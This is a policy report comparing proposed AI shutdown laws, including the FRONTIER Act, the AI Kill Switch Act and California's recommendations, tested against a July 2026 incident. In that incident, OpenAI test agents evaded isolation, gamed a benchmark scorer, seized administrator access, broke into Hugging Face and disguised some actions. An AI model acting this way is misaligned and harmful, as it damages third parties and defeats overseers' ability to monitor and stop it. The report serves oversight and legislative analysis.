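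The bill's ordinary regulation would keep some of the necessary information current. Developers would report serious incidents, and the larger ones would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. GAO would report every year on whether there were enough independent verifiers and whether they were really independent. A Secretary who issued the first order ten years after the law passed would therefore have records and outside experts to consult, but might not have anyone who had practiced issuing an order.

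### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, developers rather than officials would operate the controls, but they would have to obey orders from the Department of Homeland Security.

The trigger is a "covered incident", which is usually something that has already happened. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage also qualifies.

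These figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion, but the Kill Switch Act counts harm that has occurred, while the FRONTIER Act counts harm that might occur. A model that had killed nobody but could help to build a biological weapon might meet only the FRONTIER Act's trigger, and a model that had disabled its own monitoring during a harmless task might meet only the Kill Switch Act's.

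Officials can make a finding about a past event more easily than about a future catastrophe. A court can check logs to see whether a model failed to follow an instruction to stop, so this trigger fits the older reasoning about delegated power better than a disputed forecast does. Officials may have to wait for something to go wrong, though several of the listed events would happen before any serious harm.

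Some of the triggers look too broad. Developers often find that a model has pursued an unintended goal, for instance by passing a test without doing the task. The $100 million figure could also cover ordinary software failures. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, but this was not a loss of control in the sense of a model resisting its operators.

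The bill compensates for this breadth by grading the response. An order must be proportionate to the severity and urgency of the incident. Developers would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from processing new requests
- restrict users or block suspicious accounts
- reduce the model's computing power
- disable a single capability
- shut the model down completely

Homeland Security could start with a mild restriction, so a false alarm need not do much damage. It could order a full shutdown immediately if the danger justified it. A developer might have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm to hospitals or businesses that used the model.

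The duty to keep these controls is the bill's main advantage over the FRONTIER Act. Companies already block accounts and limit traffic routinely, so their staff would stay in practice with the milder measures. They rarely shut down a leading model for everyone, and an untested control may not work. After receiving an order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had followed the order. Officials could check compliance through audits or inspections.

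POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security Secretary would decide in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. One official would still make the decision, but the advisers lead separate institutions with their own information, unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. Homeland Security would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and governments respond to cyberattacks. CAISI, the federal center with the most experience of testing frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department, so an order based on a model's behavior would need close cooperation between the two departments.

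Within 48 hours, a company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, but the restrictions would stay in force in the meantime. It could then seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty.

The bill covers fewer companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes two tests. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If courts applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in its first months, when its dangers are least understood. Applying the test to a company's whole product line would avoid this. The cost test also becomes weaker over time, as the same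 amount of computing gets cheaper.

The bill also appears to exclude models that a developer uses only internally, and it does not count incidents that happen during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and has no exception for testing. The bill's testing exception makes sense in principle, since developers should be free to provoke bad behavior in a safe setting, but it needs a limit for behavior that spreads outside the test.

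Homeland Security could act as soon as it learned of a covered incident. But developers would have 15 days to report one, so the department might not learn of it for two weeks.

### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom formed a four-person panel in fall 2026 after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. Its members included Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Stanford professor Rob Reich. In November, Newsom released the panel's recommendations, which CalMatters summarized.

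State officials would be able to order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they considered dangerous if its developer refused to contain it. This makes the power a last resort, like the seizure of a financial company under the Dodd-Frank Act. But a developer might try to contain a system and fail, or spend several days promising to act while the system kept running. A bill would need to cover failure as well as refusal, and to say how long officials must wait.

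The panel also recommended that developers demonstrate they can shut down their models. This goes further than requiring them to have shutdown controls, because a demonstration would show whether the controls work. It would also give the company and the state some practice. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days state law now allows.

The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies so developers could not choose their own. That would address the pressure on auditors that Saurous described. The panel would also let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research.

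The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. These areas do not include shutdown orders, and the exclusivity clause in section 8 binds only federal officials, so California could still create a shutdown power. But it might be unable to require the faster incident reports it would use to decide when to order a shutdown. A developer could also face a state shutdown order for a model that the Commerce Secretary had examined and decided to leave alone. As the dispute over the Sable pipeline showed, courts can disagree about which government prevails if the statute does not specify.

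### The three designs compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A covered incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Officials consider a system dangerous and the developer refuses to contain it |
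| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90-day terms with no limit on renewals | No fixed term in Anadolu's account | A bill would have to set it |
| Review | Hearing inside the Commerce Department; courts after a final order | Reconsideration request within 48 hours; then the D.C. Circuit | A bill would have to set it |
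| Readiness duties | Incident reports; outside verifiers for the largest developers; referral of imminent risks within 72 hours | Working controls to restrict or stop a model; incident reports within 15 days | Shutdown demonstrations; incident reports within 48 hours; licensed auditors |

The FRONTIER Act has the most careful limits, while the Kill Switch Act does more to ensure that an order would work. Congress could combine the two by using the FRONTIER Act's timetable and exclusivity clause and adding the duty to maintain controls, along with California's demonstrations. It would then have to choose whether a forecast or a past event triggers the powers. Alternatively, it could use both, allowing mild measures after an incident but requiring a finding of imminent catastrophe for a full shutdown.

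### Britain and China

In Britain, such a power was proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, after a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. A cybersecurity law is well suited to orders to the operators of data centers and networks inside Britain, but it would be less useful against a model that an American company trained and ran in the United States. Britain would also risk repeating Canada's mistake if it relied on definitions written for conventional cyberattacks, because a model can escape control without attacking anyone's network.

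China relies on its general Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007 and revised in 2024. The law divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public-health events and public-security incidents, and grades them by severity. Officials use it regularly for floods and industrial accidents, so they have practice with its warnings and chains of command. But an AI emergency might not fit any of the four categories, and agencies could lose time deciding which agency should lead. A general law also doesn't require AI developers to build the controls needed to carry out an emergency order.

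### Prospects in the next Congress

The two American bills had sponsors from both parties, but neither had reached a vote by the end of November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress.

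The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act no longer fully agreed. On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. The reported changes do not concern emergency orders, so the July text remains the best guide to section 8.

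The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but an emergency power will still need Republican support. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. In *Crowell & Moring's Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress (2026)*, the law firm sees openings for bipartisan bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

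Lieu will have more influence over the outcome because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He opposes any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter standards, and he was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out why and advise Congress. Its advice could help the committees that would have to judge a Commerce Department order within days of receiving it.

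Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. The bill did not yet have statutory language to compare with that of the two introduced bills.

California may act first. Its legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A state law would cover some of the world's largest AI companies and affect their customers abroad. Foreign governments were already uneasy about this kind of control. POLITICO noted that in July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

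## Testing the proposed AI powers on the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act was law at the time. No official or court is known to have applied either bill to the attack, so the legal conclusions here are this report's own reading of the bills.

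### What happened and who knew

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and that it held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

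According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, contributed less.

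The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the answers, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training runs use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
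| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents turn out to have administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders, who repaired it; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off access on July 13 |
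| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI, which concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But nobody connected it to OpenAI for a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what OpenAI's staff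 knew relies on the company's own statements.

### The FRONTIER Act's trigger

The agents' conduct fits the FRONTIER Act's list because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The research model was probably large enough for the Act to cover, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but officials would need the training records to confirm this.

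The dispute would be about the size of the harm. Nothing public suggests that the attack on Hugging Face came close to the bill's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But the trigger concerns what a model might do next. On July 21, the Secretary could have reasoned that agents able to break into one technology company might also break into a hospital network or a payment system. OpenAI concluded that such agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

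OpenAI could have answered that the agents were trying to get a better test score and that nothing they did suggested a danger to life. That argument is reasonable, but a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and the bill's loose definition of "imminent" would have made it easier for the Secretary to make one. The trigger was therefore probably met by July 20, based on OpenAI's logs and Hugging Face's records.

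The case that the trigger was met before the attack is much weaker. On July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services, which falls far short of a billion dollars in damage. The evidence of danger was stronger between July 13 and July 20, but an order must name the developer and the model, and no official could have done so.

### The Kill Switch Act's trigger

The Kill Switch Act looks easier to satisfy, because its covered incidents include the pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend. The agents pursued such a goal on either OpenAI's or METR's account of their motives.

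However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents entered another company's servers. The bill supports this reading by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could claim that the exception covered everything the agents did during the evaluation.

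The exception also has a perverse result. Some of the unauthorized internet access in May happened during training, which is not obviously a test, so that minor episode might have been a covered incident while the attack on Hugging Face was not. An amendment could end the exception as soon as a system gains access to anything the developer left out of the test.

The drafters probably didn't have this kind of case in mind. The posted text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, relays concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, and the date also counts against those concerns.

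A second obstacle is that the bill tests a system's revenue from the previous year. OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, had no revenue in 2025. Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI qualified through its older products and that the bill then covered all of its large models. The department must also update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after, so it could settle the question in advance.

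The Kill Switch Act's trigger was met if the testing exception applied only within OpenAI's network and the Act covered the company's internal models. Both points are open to serious dispute. Homeland Security would have had to resolve them in the first hours, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that neither was true.

### When the government would have heard

Both bills also require reports, and the thresholds for reporting are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an order. In the July text from the US House of Representatives, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model, even if it harms nobody. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. The table shows when reports would have been due if each of OpenAI's discoveries had counted as a reportable incident.

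| OpenAI's discovery | FRONTIER Act report due | Kill Switch Act report due |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: message board and unauthorized internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: alert about agents in a test | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: administrator control of an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: link to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines for the first three discoveries all fall before the attack on July 11. Under the Kill Switch Act, a report on the July 5 discovery could have arrived a week after the attack ended.

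OpenAI probably would not have reported anything in May or June, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control" and the on-call staff evidently did not think they were looking at one. The July 5 discovery would have been much harder to leave unreported, since agents had created their own administrator accounts. Commerce would then have known by July 8, and its Under Secretary for AI Security could have required an outside assessment. The assessors could hardly have finished within three days, and the tests had already resumed. The realistic benefit is smaller, in that an outsider might have asked OpenAI why it was safe to continue.

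### What an order would have added

OpenAI did much of what an order would have required. On July 20 it blocked the ExploitGym test and cut off network access for its research systems. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it.

An order on July 21 could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack had ended eight days earlier. It might have brought the full shutdown forward by up to four days. The order's main advantage would have been outside checks on whether the model had stopped. On July 29, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found that another version of the model was still handling a little traffic. So a company acting in good faith can be wrong about whether it has stopped a model. An inspector with a complete list of running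 models might have found that version sooner under the Kill Switch Act's compliance checks.

An order would also have taken the decision to restart away from OpenAI, which resumed cyber tests two days after finding the compromise on July 5. The attack grew out of those new runs. But the FRONTIER Act's trigger was unlikely to be met on July 5, so officials would probably have lacked the evidence to keep the tests closed when doing so would have been most useful.

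The Commerce Secretary could have used the powers with almost no effect on customers. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol had many more users, but in OpenAI's experiments, its normal product settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during the test. The Secretary could have banned tests without those settings and left the public product unrestricted.

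These benefits are modest because OpenAI cooperated. The incident can't show how well an order would work against a company that denied the problem or refused to stop.

### Speed and reach

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill-switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, because the agents were inside Hugging Face for about three days and officials would have needed another week to learn who should receive the order to stop.

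The best reply is that the danger lasted longer than the attack. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems, partly with material the earlier agents had left behind. Warning signs had also begun 46 days before the break-in, so time was short largely because information was not passed on.

The developer still has to be the first to stop a model. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Under its new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. False alarms would be common, but pausing an internal test for an afternoon is far less disruptive than withdrawing a public model. A law could require a similar rule and use government orders only to keep a dangerous model stopped.

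Thierer also objects that American law does not govern Chinese or other foreign systems. Copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also beyond the law's reach, and neither bill provides a solution.

Representative Ted Lieu replies that the danger is already coming from models that companies keep to themselves. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) cites unauthorized hacks by advanced closed-weight models. The July incident fits, because both models ran on systems OpenAI controlled and the company could turn them off. A shutdown power is thus useful for the newest models while their developers hold the only copies. It may not stay useful, since OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use similar groups of agents. Potential victims will need better defenses whether or not Congress passes a shutdown law.

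### Harm to users and misuse of the power

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses without a second model ready to take over could lose a system they depend on. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June, when an export order led the company to withdraw them for everyone.

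Limited orders are the best answer, and in July an order could have stopped only internal testing. The Kill Switch Act also tells Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its shutdown rules, but the department only has to consider requiring backups. If the backup is an earlier version of the same model, it may share the fault, so a hospital or a power company would be safer with one from a different developer.

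The objection about political misuse is harder to answer. Thierer calls a government kill switch over communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. *Reason* notes that a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because people feared it would harm free speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives AI companies a more recent reason to worry.

Supporters can reply that officials already act against AI companies under laws written for other purposes. A dedicated statute could stop officials from using those laws this way, as the FRONTIER Act attempts to do. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so officials could still use whichever law limited them least.

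The trigger also makes selective enforcement easy. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a method its developer did not intend, occurs in all current frontier models. If each case outside testing counts as pursuing an unintended goal, every leading developer has probably had a covered incident, and Homeland Security could choose which developer to punish. The requirement that an order be proportionate would help, but a narrower trigger would help more, such as one that applies only when a model enters a system without permission or resists an instruction to stop.

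### Minimum standards and near misses

Thierer also worries that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety, creating what he calls a "false baseline of safety". The 15-day reporting limit could have this effect. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its findings on the day it made the connection, but a slower company might feel that it had done well just by meeting the legal deadline.

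But the incident gives little reason to think competition had produced a high standard. In late August, one of the world's leading AI companies was still developing tools to find and halt tests across its whole organization. A requirement to have such tools in advance would have raised its standard. Thierer's example of commercial drones is about slow approvals holding back an industry, not companies treating a minimum as a target.

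Companies are less likely to treat a minimum standard as the most they need to do if the standard keeps rising. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to revise its shutdown rules every year. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke an outside verifier's license if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

The final objection, from people who want a stronger law, is that a power reserved for catastrophes may leave officials unable to act on a serious near miss. One of the investigators who worked with METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If the Secretary had read the catastrophe threshold literally, the FRONTIER Act might not have allowed any order.

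Lowering the threshold for a shutdown would make the power easier to misuse. Requiring an investigation is a better response to near misses, because the most useful thing to learn from one is why it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behavior back to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. An emergency order is poorly suited to this because officials may lift it long before the investigation ends.

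METR's work shows the value and the weakness of a voluntary investigation. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates that METR could study and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to providing that right, because it would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony.

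### The duties that cannot be dormant

A legislature could leave the power to halt a model unused for decades, but some of the duties that support it have to apply every day, and the July incident suggests which ones.

Reporting comes first, because an emergency order must name the developer it applies to. Developers should have to report escapes within about three days, including escapes by internal models and escapes during tests. Victims also need a place to report. By the time the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. If one office had held both that evidence and a report of OpenAI's July 5 discovery, it might have connected them before July 20. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit an incident report, so Hugging Face could have used the same system as OpenAI.

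A developer also has to know that it can stop its models. It needs a current list of every running version, a tested way to halt each one, and someone on duty with the authority to do it. The Kill Switch Act would require the technical ability, but neither bill requires a rehearsal. OpenAI is now clarifying who may pause or end an activity during an incident. A company that waits for a government order before deciding this will lose hours. A yearly drill witnessed by an inspector, like the demonstrations that California's panel recommended, would reveal versions missing from the list and unclear responsibilities before an emergency.

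Reliable records are just as important, because the government's finding will depend on them. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors use. Even if both statements are true, an official deciding whether to halt a model shouldn't have to rely on a record the model could have altered. Developers should store logs out of their agents' reach and keep them long enough for an outsider to compare them with a victim's records.

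These duties could overwhelm officials if the law defined an incident too broadly. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs after the attack, and a rule that covered every attempt to cheat would produce more reports than any agency could read. A workable rule would require a report whenever a model gained access to a system, account or network that its developer had not allowed it to use, even if it did no harm. The May, July 5 and Hugging Face episodes would all have qualified, but ordinary cheating inside a test would not.
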